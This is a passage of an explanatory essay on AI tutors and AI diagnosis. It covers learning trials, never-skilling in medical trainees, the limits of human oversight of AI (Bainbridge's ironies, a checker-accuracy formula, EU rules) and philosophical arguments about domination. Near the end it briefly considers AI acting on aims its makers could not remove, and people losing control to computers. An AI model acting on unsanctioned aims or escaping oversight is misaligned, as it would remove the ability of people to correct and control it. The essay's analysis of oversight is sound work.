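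Purpose-built tutors have done well too. In a 2025 paper, Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, who took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a paper on middle-school science, the students learned more from the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. The comparison was demanding, since the class used active learning, in which students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. The instructors had designed the tutor to go one step at a time and not give away whole solutions. But the test came straight after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much the students remembered later.

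In Nigeria, the World Bank tested after-school English sessions in which pupils used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, with a teacher guiding them. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations over six weeks, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time on English with a teacher.

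*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, a trial on Eedi's maths platform, where British pupils can chat with human tutors. When the 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, got a question wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat. Some chats were with a human tutor. In others, Google's AI wrote the messages and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

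Pupils who had chatted with the AI answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with a human tutor and 56.2% for those who had received a pre-written hint. The AI's advantage over human tutors could be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so it is safest to conclude that the supervised AI was about as good as a human tutor. Google was testing its own product, and pupils often started the next topic soon after getting help.

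The AI affected tutors as well as pupils. Some tutors said they had learned new ways to explain things from its drafts, and one admitted to "being disappointed" at getting a session without drafts.

*StudentBench* (2026) also found AI and human tutors equally good, for adults preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. But it had no group that practised alone, so it can't show how much either kind of tutor added. That comparison matters because the Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor did no better than pupils practising alone.

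### What separates the good results from the bad

In most of these trials, learners did badly when AI did the task for them and well when it helped them do the task. AI can help by giving hints, but pupils on Eedi did worse with pre-written hints than with conversations, presumably because a pre-written hint can't respond to what the pupil says next. The engineers who scored 86% show that learners can also learn something from a full answer if they analyse it afterwards.

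This explanation is still unproven. Fan's review found only three experiments that randomly assigned the kind of help, and none that controlled how much of the thinking learners did. In the rest, learners chose whether to ask for answers or explanations, and the more motivated ones may have chosen explanations.

Supervision is another common feature of the successful trials. Teachers guided the Nigerian sessions, and human tutors read every AI message on Eedi. But neither trial compared the same AI with and without supervision. The Eedi tutors sent about three-quarters of the messages unchanged or with tiny edits, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because pupils who already had the answer got fed up with more questions. An unsupervised version might be just as accurate but lose the interest of more pupils.

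In a classroom trial, pupils also have only the tutor they are given, but at home they can open ordinary ChatGPT when the hints become annoying. Estonia's school app, which is meant to withhold answers, has this problem. So does STEPS, the chemistry tutor described in *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* (Wang, Arens and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to help students plan a solution without revealing it. Such tutors can help pupils who want to learn, but they can't stop others from copying answers elsewhere.

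If learners still have AI when they take the final test, the result measures their performance with AI rather than their skill. The Turkish trial shows how misleading that can be, which is a reason to be wary of large average gains. Fan cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) with an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT. Reviews that separate aided from unaided results are much less favourable. A more careful meta-analysis in maths education found a gain of 0.42, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.72 and signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In another review of 56 studies, only 21% were large enough to meet a minimum standard.

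*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Smarter models may not teach much better, or the studies may have been too few and too varied to show a difference.

For some skills, there is a good argument that testing people without AI is artificial, since they will have it for the rest of their lives. Schools no longer worry much about whether pupils can use a slide rule. The argument is weaker for skills that other skills build on. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, without which a pupil can't get far in algebra. Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial, worries that students who lean on AI won't build the skills they need even to use it well, Knowledge at Wharton reports. The engineers' poor scores on finding errors support this. Someone who can't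 read code can still ask an AI to write it, but can check whether it works only by running it or asking another AI.

### Whether the effects last

Few studies have followed learners for more than a week. Fan describes one by Barcaui, in which 120 students studied a subject either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The trial is small, but it comes closest to measuring whether students retain what they learn, which is what matters to a school.

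Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. All of them attempted problems with AI help before being taught the material. They then either studied with AI however they liked or did one of two kinds of spaced practice (recalling the material at intervals). How much they retained depended on how this later practice was structured. Since every student began with AI, the study can't show whether they would have remembered more or less without that start.

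The largest body of evidence comes from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) compares students' work on maths problems before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It focuses mainly on word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot. After the release, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised. Their scores on these problems rose in unsupervised work and fell in supervised tests.

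The pandemic or a weaker intake of students is unlikely to explain this pattern, because weaker students should have done worse both with and without supervision. Cheating on the final test can't explain it either, because the decline appeared only under supervision. But the researchers inferred AI use from behaviour rather than observing it directly, and students may have changed in other ways over the same years. Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

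Data from competitive programmers point the same way, with a similar weakness. Fan summarises *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) as finding that a style of practice typical of AI users was associated with smaller gains in skill, but only among people who seemed to use AI in place of their own work. The study does not claim that AI caused the smaller gains.

There is decent evidence that some students now learn less from some of their homework, but none yet that a generation is growing up unable to do maths. No study has linked what individual students ask a general chatbot to what they can do by themselves years later, and Fan argues that AI companies' records can't settle the matter because they contain no later tests.

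### Medical trainees

Never-skilling would do the most obvious harm in medicine, because today's trainees will be checking the AI doctors of 2040. Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, warned of this in *The Guardian* in August 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), they argue that doctors who have forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but those who never learned might not.

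Bajaj and Sakran's main example is the list of possible diagnoses that senior doctors ask trainees to produce. Trainees used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what they had missed, partly because the omissions were embarrassing. Now they can ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list, including conditions they would never have thought of. Bajaj and Sakran think this makes AI different from earlier medical technology such as scanners, which let doctors see more, because a chatbot takes over the reasoning that training is supposed to build.

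The physician Rachael Bedard wrote in September that AI was making her a better doctor, but that she worried it was making doctors-in-training worse (reprinted in The Straits Times as *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse*, 2026). She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident of keeping up with an ever-growing mass of facts, which AI supplies. Her students and residents (doctors in specialist training) have yet to master what doctors do.

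However, beginners often learn more from studying a good solution than from struggling to find one. Research on the expertise reversal effect suggests that guidance helps novices most and hinders them later, as they gain expertise. A trainee could learn a great deal by comparing a complete list of diagnoses with one they had already written, but would learn much less by reading the complete list out on the ward round as their own.

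Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes a medical student who noticed himself slipping into the second habit. He said he had been using AI after virtually every patient and felt "dirty" presenting its output to senior doctors as his own thinking. One evening he realised that he hadn't thought about a single patient independently that day. From then on, he made himself settle on a diagnosis before consulting AI.

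Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* describes three ways never-skilling could happen, which Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his team proposed. Trainees may never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust AI and when to check it. Or they may lose the habit of watching their own reasoning and noticing when they are unsure. There is already some evidence for the second, because staff without specialist training accepted more of the AI's mistakes in the wound-care experiments.

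#### What the data on trainees show

Direct studies of medical trainees are mostly favourable to AI, but they don't test Bajaj and Sakran's concern. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a 2026 review of AI in ear, nose and throat training, describes an AI-assisted course that adjusted to each trainee's level. Students and residents who took it gained more knowledge than those taught traditionally.

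*AI-Powered Problem- and Case-based Learning in Medical and Dental Education* pooled four small studies with 212 students in total. Knowledge scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher with AI, which the paper misleadingly reports as 46%. The advantage was smaller, at 0.31 standard deviations, when the comparison students also learned from cases but without AI. In Sri Lanka, medical students who used AI under a tutor's guidance improved from a median score of 4 to 7, and so did the comparison group (*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*).

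In all of these studies, someone had designed the AI use as a lesson. A resident who consults AI on a phone at three in the morning is in a different position, closer to that of the engineers who were told to hurry. Cottingham mentions a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors on X-rays when they used AI, but this measures their performance with AI rather than the skill they acquired. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) raises concerns about never-skilling but concedes that systematic evidence is limited. Laurah Turner, who runs AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that so far "we just have sparks of signal".

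It is therefore reasonable to fear never-skilling among doctors, though there is no direct evidence of it. The studies of Turkish pupils and software engineers make it more plausible, because both groups were also learning to reason through problems under time pressure. But medical training lasts for years, and supervisors ask trainees difficult questions, so they may catch many gaps in skill that a 35-minute experiment can't.

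#### Regular cases without AI

Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases regularly without AI, much as American regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids, and to accept that these will be less efficient. Such practice is sometimes unplanned. In *Schooled by AI*, Yousry (2026) describes a team of American residents on a mission trip to Uganda who lost power, and with it an AI tool they had been using.

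Practice without AI makes more sense for learners than for the Polish endoscopists, who probably lost vigilance rather than skill, if they lost anything. Trainees don't have the skill yet and would develop it by handling cases without AI.

Other proposals concern when trainees should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting their access to clinical AI until they have reached basic competence, then monitoring them over the following years for signs of never-skilling. Nan Liu's team would have students show that they can reason independently, then practise finding an AI's errors, and only then work with it on real problems. Turner's college, by contrast, includes AI exercises from the first year. Nobody has compared the two approaches. A ban would also be hard to enforce on students who have ChatGPT on their phones.

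As with colonoscopy, switching AI off for practice may mean worse care for the patient, unless the case is old or simulated. The medical student's rule of settling on a diagnosis before asking the AI also avoids this problem. It takes a few extra minutes, and the patient benefits from both opinions. It would also leave a record of how often trainees were right before seeing the AI's answer, which is information we currently lack. But the rule only works if trainees think first, and a tired one could type in any diagnosis to get to the answer.

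Exams are a partial safeguard. Medical licensing exams in the United States don't allow chatbots, so a student who has learned no medicine should still fail. But the exams rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, where the right diagnosis is among the options. A student could pass them and still be unable to come up with the list that Bajaj and Sakran describe. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want assessments to put more weight on producing answers as well as recognising them.

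## Whether human oversight of AI still works

Hospitals, schools and lawmakers rely on people to catch AI mistakes. A doctor who never learned to list the possible diagnoses for a patient can still approve an AI's list, but that approval does little to protect the patient because the doctor is unlikely to notice if a diagnosis is missing.

### What an overseer needs

A reviewer needs competence, information, time and authority to oversee an AI properly. The reviewer must know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and must see the evidence as well as the answer. A radiologist can check an AI's answer against the scan, but a doctor who sees only an AI's summary of a consultation can't tell what it left out. The reviewer also needs time to look at the evidence, and the authority to change the result without being punished for slowing things down.

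Human reviewers often run out of time before anything else. If 30 pupils each receive 40 messages from an AI tutor in a lesson, a teacher would need 100 minutes to read them all at five seconds each. The human tutors on Eedi's maths platform could approve every message only because doing so was their whole job.

Human oversight gets harder when the AI does more by itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. Agents often ask users to approve one action after another, and many users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan. If companies train new models on users' approvals, careless ones could make those models worse. The paper is an argument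 rather than an experiment, and much of its evidence comes from software development. But a doctor who supervises an AI that renews prescriptions all day would be in a similar position.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers ran into the problem of human oversight long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which a machine handles normal operation and a person steps in when something goes wrong.

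The central irony is that the better the machine works, the less practice people get at the job they must take over when it fails. An operator who has only watched for years is in some ways a beginner again, yet needs more than ordinary skill, because something has usually gone wrong by the time they step in. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have their skills. This was an early version of the worry about never-skilling.

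Watching for rare faults is also very difficult. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Better attention would not solve everything, however. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because when the two disagree, the operator has little reason to think the computer is wrong.

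Some of this applies less to medicine. A doctor who reviews diagnoses has to make a decision about every patient and often has time to think, unlike someone monitoring a display that rarely changes. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, so automation can be worthwhile even if it leaves the people in reserve less practised. But once an AI system is more accurate than doctors, they too have to decide whether to trust its judgement or their own when the two differ.

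Bainbridge recommended that people do some manual work in each shift and train on simulators, and that machines be designed to fail in obvious ways. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because people rarely have to step in. That spending is hard to justify to a hospital that bought an AI system to save money.

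### When a checker lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones by changing them. Their joint accuracy is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part counts the right answers that the person keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers that the person fixes. The AI alone would score *a*, so the person helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ah*, which means *c* must be greater than *ha*/(1 − *a*).

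At *a* = 0.90, *c* must exceed 9*h*, and at *a* = 0.99 it must exceed 99*h*. The threshold rises because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that a checker could wrongly change. In 1,000 cases, an AI that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors. A checker who fixed all 10 but wrongly changed 11 of the 990 correct answers would leave 11 errors instead of 10.

The table follows one checker, who fixes half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers, as the AI improves:

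| AI's accuracy alone | What *c* must exceed | Accuracy with this checker | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4*h* | 86.00% | +6.00 |
| 90% | 9*h* | 90.50% | +0.50 |
| 95% | 19*h* | 92.75% | −2.25 |
| 99% | 99*h* | 94.55% | −4.45 |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but goes from useful to harmful because the AI improves. A hospital in the last row's situation would be paying doctors to make its results worse, so dropping the review would save money and raise its measured accuracy.

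A checker who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful if they step in selectively. For example, a pharmacist who could never match the AI's diagnoses can still notice that the patient is allergic to the drug it recommends. A checker who ignores the AI's answers and always substitutes their own helps only if they are right more often than the AI.

Reviewing fewer cases may therefore work better than reviewing them all. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and marks 100 of the cases as uncertain. It gets 70 of those right, and 880 of the remaining 900. If the checker in the table reviews everything, accuracy falls to 92.75%. If they review only the uncertain cases, they fix 15 errors and spoil 3.5 right answers on average, and accuracy rises to 96.15%. But then nobody looks at the 20 cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

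The formula also weights all errors equally. At 99% accuracy, the checker in the table makes about ten right answers wrong for every error they fix, but they could still be worth having if they catch fatal mistakes and introduce only trivial ones. A hospital also can't know *a* unless someone checks the AI's answers against what turned out to be wrong with the patients, so it would need some human review to make the case for dropping it.

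### Doctors and AI working together

In the best-known trial of physicians with a chatbot, from 2024, Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through difficult written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians gained almost nothing from a model that far outscored them, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

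Later results were better. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care when information arrived in stages, though they add that the gains may depend on training or a structured way of working. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used one of two structured methods or conventional resources. In both structured methods, the clinician and an AI system assessed the case independently, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance.

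The Spanish experiment with simulated patients offers a rough test of the accuracy formula. The AI's leading suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, or 64%. Doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 73 of those 89, so they lost 16 right answers, and *h* is 18%. Their first diagnosis was correct in 79 consultations overall, so they can have fixed only about 6 of the AI's 51 errors, and *c* is 12%. To improve on the AI's suggestions, they would have needed to fix more than 16 of the 51, or 31%.

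These counts are small and may overstate the AI's performance, because it could mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely. When Cusacovich and colleagues compared lists of up to three diagnoses, assisted doctors and the AI did about equally well. The AI's own score also depended partly on a doctor's skill, because it listened to consultations in which a doctor asked the questions.

The AI seemed to help most with hard cases. In the hardest quarter, doctors did 44 percentage points better with it, and in the easiest quarter they did 8 points worse. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors got wrong. Some cases will have been counted as hard only by chance, and doctors would have done better on those the next time with or without AI. Consultations took 11% longer with the AI, or about 35 seconds.

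The most impressive recent result comes from MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that beat physicians on simulated cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. One language model plays five doctors, who between them keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the quality of the work. The researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, in which a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for any further information.

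A second language model holds the case file and answers the questions. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as potentially problematic. A third model scores the final diagnosis.

The version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 got 83% of these complex cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

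| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 (accuracy score) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, 2026 (first diagnosis) | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| MAI-DxO, 2026 (hard cases) | 36% | Not tested | 83% |

The rows use different cases and scores, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any row. The last comparison is unfair to the doctors, because in practice a generalist stuck on a strange case would call a specialist.

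MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. To avoid lowering that accuracy, a human checker would have to correct a share of its wrong answers nearly five times as large as the share of its right answers they spoil. A generalist who replaced all its diagnoses with their own would cut accuracy to 36%, so they would have to know when to leave its answers alone. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. As EconoTimes describes it, the study would again measure MAI-DxO and physicians separately.

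OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning in a 2026 study, including on real emergency cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) suggests using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively. This keeps the doctor in charge, but the trials above suggest it also gives up some accuracy.

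Doctors have gained more from AI that marks something on an image than from AI that gives a diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be because a mark is easier to check. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, doctors will oversee chatbots less well than they oversee scan-reading software, even when both make the same number of mistakes.

### Errors that no single clinician could see

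Sometimes even an expert with plenty of time can't spot the problem. Epic, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a 2021 study that Sánchez describes, researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have ranked the one with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

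Ward staff could not work this out themselves. They saw one alert at a time, and a false alarm about a very sick patient can look like sensible caution. When the model missed a case, it produced no alert for them to review. Working it out required comparing thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients.

Bias can stay hidden in the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness when choosing patients for extra care. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have seen nothing odd. In the researchers' simulation, measuring illness directly raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

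Researchers did find both faults, but they had data on tens of thousands of patients. Sánchez recommends that hospitals test a system on local patients before using it, report its performance separately for different groups and monitor for changes in the incoming data. These checks take far fewer people than reviewing every case, and they don't require anyone to outthink the AI. But someone has to record what happened to the patients, and nobody does that when a person asks a chatbot about a rash at home.

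### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In education, the high-risk list includes AI that decides admissions, grades pupils or watches for cheating in exams, but a chatbot that only explains algebra can fall outside it.

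These articles cover competence, information and authority fairly well, but neither sets a minimum time for each decision. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it every time. Sánchez adds that a person can meet a requirement for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. A court might decide that this isn't the effective oversight Article 14 requires, but that duty does not yet apply.

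The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that grades pupils. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices, the amendment moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Utah is letting AI systems act first and reducing human review in stages. In one pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctronic told Politico in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and then the AI would handle that class by itself.

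The other pilot began in October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

This approach usefully measures the AI's accuracy before trusting it, but the samples are small. If a doctor finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That upper limit falls to 1.2% after 250 prescriptions without an error and 0.6% after 500. Such rates are probably acceptable for acne cream, but an error in one prescription in 80 would be alarming for a medicine that can kill at the wrong dose. The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every error, and someone who has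 just approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not check the next ten carefully.

### Reasons for oversight besides accuracy

The accuracy formula assumes that every case has a right answer, but many medical decisions depend on what the patient wants. An AI may be right that an 88-year-old woman has a slow-growing cancer and that surgery would give her a few more months, and she may still prefer to stay at home. A doctor who knows her might think to ask what she wants, but an AI could ask too and might have more time to listen. The importance of patients' wishes is therefore a stronger argument for consulting patients than for having a doctor check the AI.

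Accountability is another reason for keeping a person involved. A patient harmed by a doctor can complain about a named professional, who could lose their licence. Sánchez notes that when an AI system contributed to the harm, responsibility may be spread across the developer, the hospital and the clinician. Patients need someone to answer for the decision, but that doesn't have to be a person who looked at their case. The law already holds manufacturers responsible for faulty equipment, for example.

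European data protection law generally lets people who want to contest a decision demand that a human step in, if a computer alone made the decision and it significantly affects them. Reviewing a complaint is easier than checking every decision in advance, because the reviewer has a single decision to examine, a reason to doubt it and usually more time. But people can complain only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and patients often don't notice a missed diagnosis.

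Human oversight also depends on how much authority the overseer has. In August 2020, after exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator set A-level grades with a statistical formula that lowered nearly 40% of teachers' assessments. Pupils protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. An official reviewing one pupil at a time could have corrected individual mistakes, but fixing the general problem required the power to withdraw the whole system.

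### Checkers who take the blame

A reviewer with no realistic chance of catching errors can still be useful to a company or hospital as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human closest to the accident takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Bainbridge had already described this kind of work as one of the worst types of job, boring but very responsible, with no chance to build the skills that the responsibility requires.

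Sánchez points out that doctors may also be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. In September 2026 the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol reported in *The BMJ* that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Courts may soon have to decide who is responsible for errors that doctors could not have caught, though these claims don't show that doctors are already being blamed for them.

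People who could be held liable for a mistake may check more carefully. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice other than that the AI gave it, and to write that reason down. This record would help a careful doctor defend a decision, but it would be less useful for exposing a careless doctor, who could have the AI write the reason.

Companies could also bear more of the risk. Politico reported that Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI. A company that pays for errors has a reason to find them, and it doesn't need to claim that a doctor checked each prescription renewal.

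Hospitals could also measure whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI, but warns that a rate near zero could mean blind acceptance or a very good system. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a clinician who catches every mistake has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in 200 cases. Hospitals can therefore learn little about any one doctor from the override rate over a few weeks.

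Planting known errors would measure *c* much faster. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images. But Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a computer if someone makes it fail more often. A hospital would also have to withdraw every planted error before it reached a patient. Planted errors can't measure *h*, the share of right answers that the checker changes to wrong ones. To measure that, the hospital would have to follow up the patients whose diagnosis the doctor changed and find out whether the doctor or the AI had been right.

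## Subordination and the comparison with pets

Someone who can't tell when an AI doctor is wrong may depend on it, but that doesn't make them subordinate to it. A patient under anaesthetic depends almost completely on the surgeon, but the patient agreed to the operation, could have refused it and can sue if the surgeon was careless. The surgeon also has no say in what the patient does the following week.

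Rulers often control people who don't need them. Farmers under military occupation may have to give soldiers a share of every harvest and get nothing in return. They are subordinate to the army, but by the withdrawal test they don't depend on it, because they would be better off if it left.

### Power that its holder never uses

The best-known modern account of this kind of power comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. He belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which has no connection with the American party. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition, by which one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

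1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference affects choices that the other party could otherwise make.

None of these conditions requires actual interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master always leaves him alone. The slave is free if freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, which philosophers call negative liberty. Pettit thinks he plainly isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave has to live with that in mind.

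Pettit calls interference arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect what the people affected see as their own interests. A speed limit interferes with drivers but doesn't necessarily dominate them, because they can challenge a fine in court and vote for politicians who would change the limit. Pettit's test is whether people can "more or less effectively contest the decision", and he accepts that domination comes in degrees.

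Suppose the AI that renews prescriptions in Utah refuses to renew a woman's blood-pressure tablets. It has interfered with her choice, but it has very little power over her because a doctor could prescribe the same tablets the next day. Now suppose that doctors stop renewing prescriptions, pharmacies accept only the AI's decisions, and appeals go to another copy of the same model. Even if the AI were exactly as accurate as before and never refused her again, it would dominate her by Pettit's definition, or whoever controls it would.

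Human doctors also have power over medicines, but few patients feel enslaved by their doctors. Patients can usually ask another doctor, complain to a licensing body or sue. Where there is only one doctor and no regulator, that doctor dominates patients much as the AI in the example does. Replacing a doctor with an AI therefore doesn't have to increase domination, and could reduce it if patients gained a new right of appeal.

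An AI tutor that only explains algebra has hardly any power in this sense, but an AI that decides who gets a school diploma has a great deal, because employers and universities ask for the diploma and pupils can't get it anywhere else. In 2020, English pupils got their formula-based exam grades overturned partly because the government could go back to teachers' assessments. Those assessments wouldn't have existed if AI tutors had done all the teaching and marking.

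### Whether the AI or its owner would hold the power

Hamilton discusses a 2022 article by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that an algorithm can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. They think automated government could even reduce domination, since an official may treat people differently when hungry or in a bad mood. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may pass on the will of the people who made it.

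Hamilton is more worried than they are. He argues that advertising and social media algorithms already let technology companies influence what people do and think, and that national governments struggle to hold companies to account when they operate across borders and change their products quickly. But he points out that the two positions are compatible, because both attribute most of the danger to the people behind the algorithm.

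That seems right for AI tutors and AI doctors today. A pupil in El Salvador who learns from an AI tutor is subject to the government, which chose the system and runs the school, and to some extent to xAI, which can change how the tutor behaves. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence is exposed to a company that earns its money from drug advertising. If the company adjusted its answers to suit advertisers, doctors might prescribe differently without knowing why. There is no evidence that it does this, but in Pettit's terms the company's power matters even if it never uses it.

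The difference between an AI and its owner matters in practice because people can sue a company, tax it or break it up, and in a democracy they can vote out a government that signs a bad contract. These measures would not help much against an AI that acted on aims its makers had not given it and could not remove. Sparks and Jayaram's argument would also be weaker, because such a system would have something close to a will. People who compare humans to pets nearly always have this kind of AI in mind.

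### Where the comparison with pets comes from

The comparison with pets is older than computers. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler later developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a fictional author warns that people may come to rank below machines as horses and dogs now rank below people, and complains that many seem willing to accept this because they expect to be better off.

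The most famous comparison with pets comes from a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, an early robot. In it, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that people might never regain control from computers once they had lost it. "If we're lucky," Minsky supposedly added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." The article had just described society's growing dependence on computers, including doctors who were beginning to rely on them for diagnosis. Asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous computer, Minsky replied that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be "like cutting off its food supply". So the fear that dependence leads to subordination existed by 1970.

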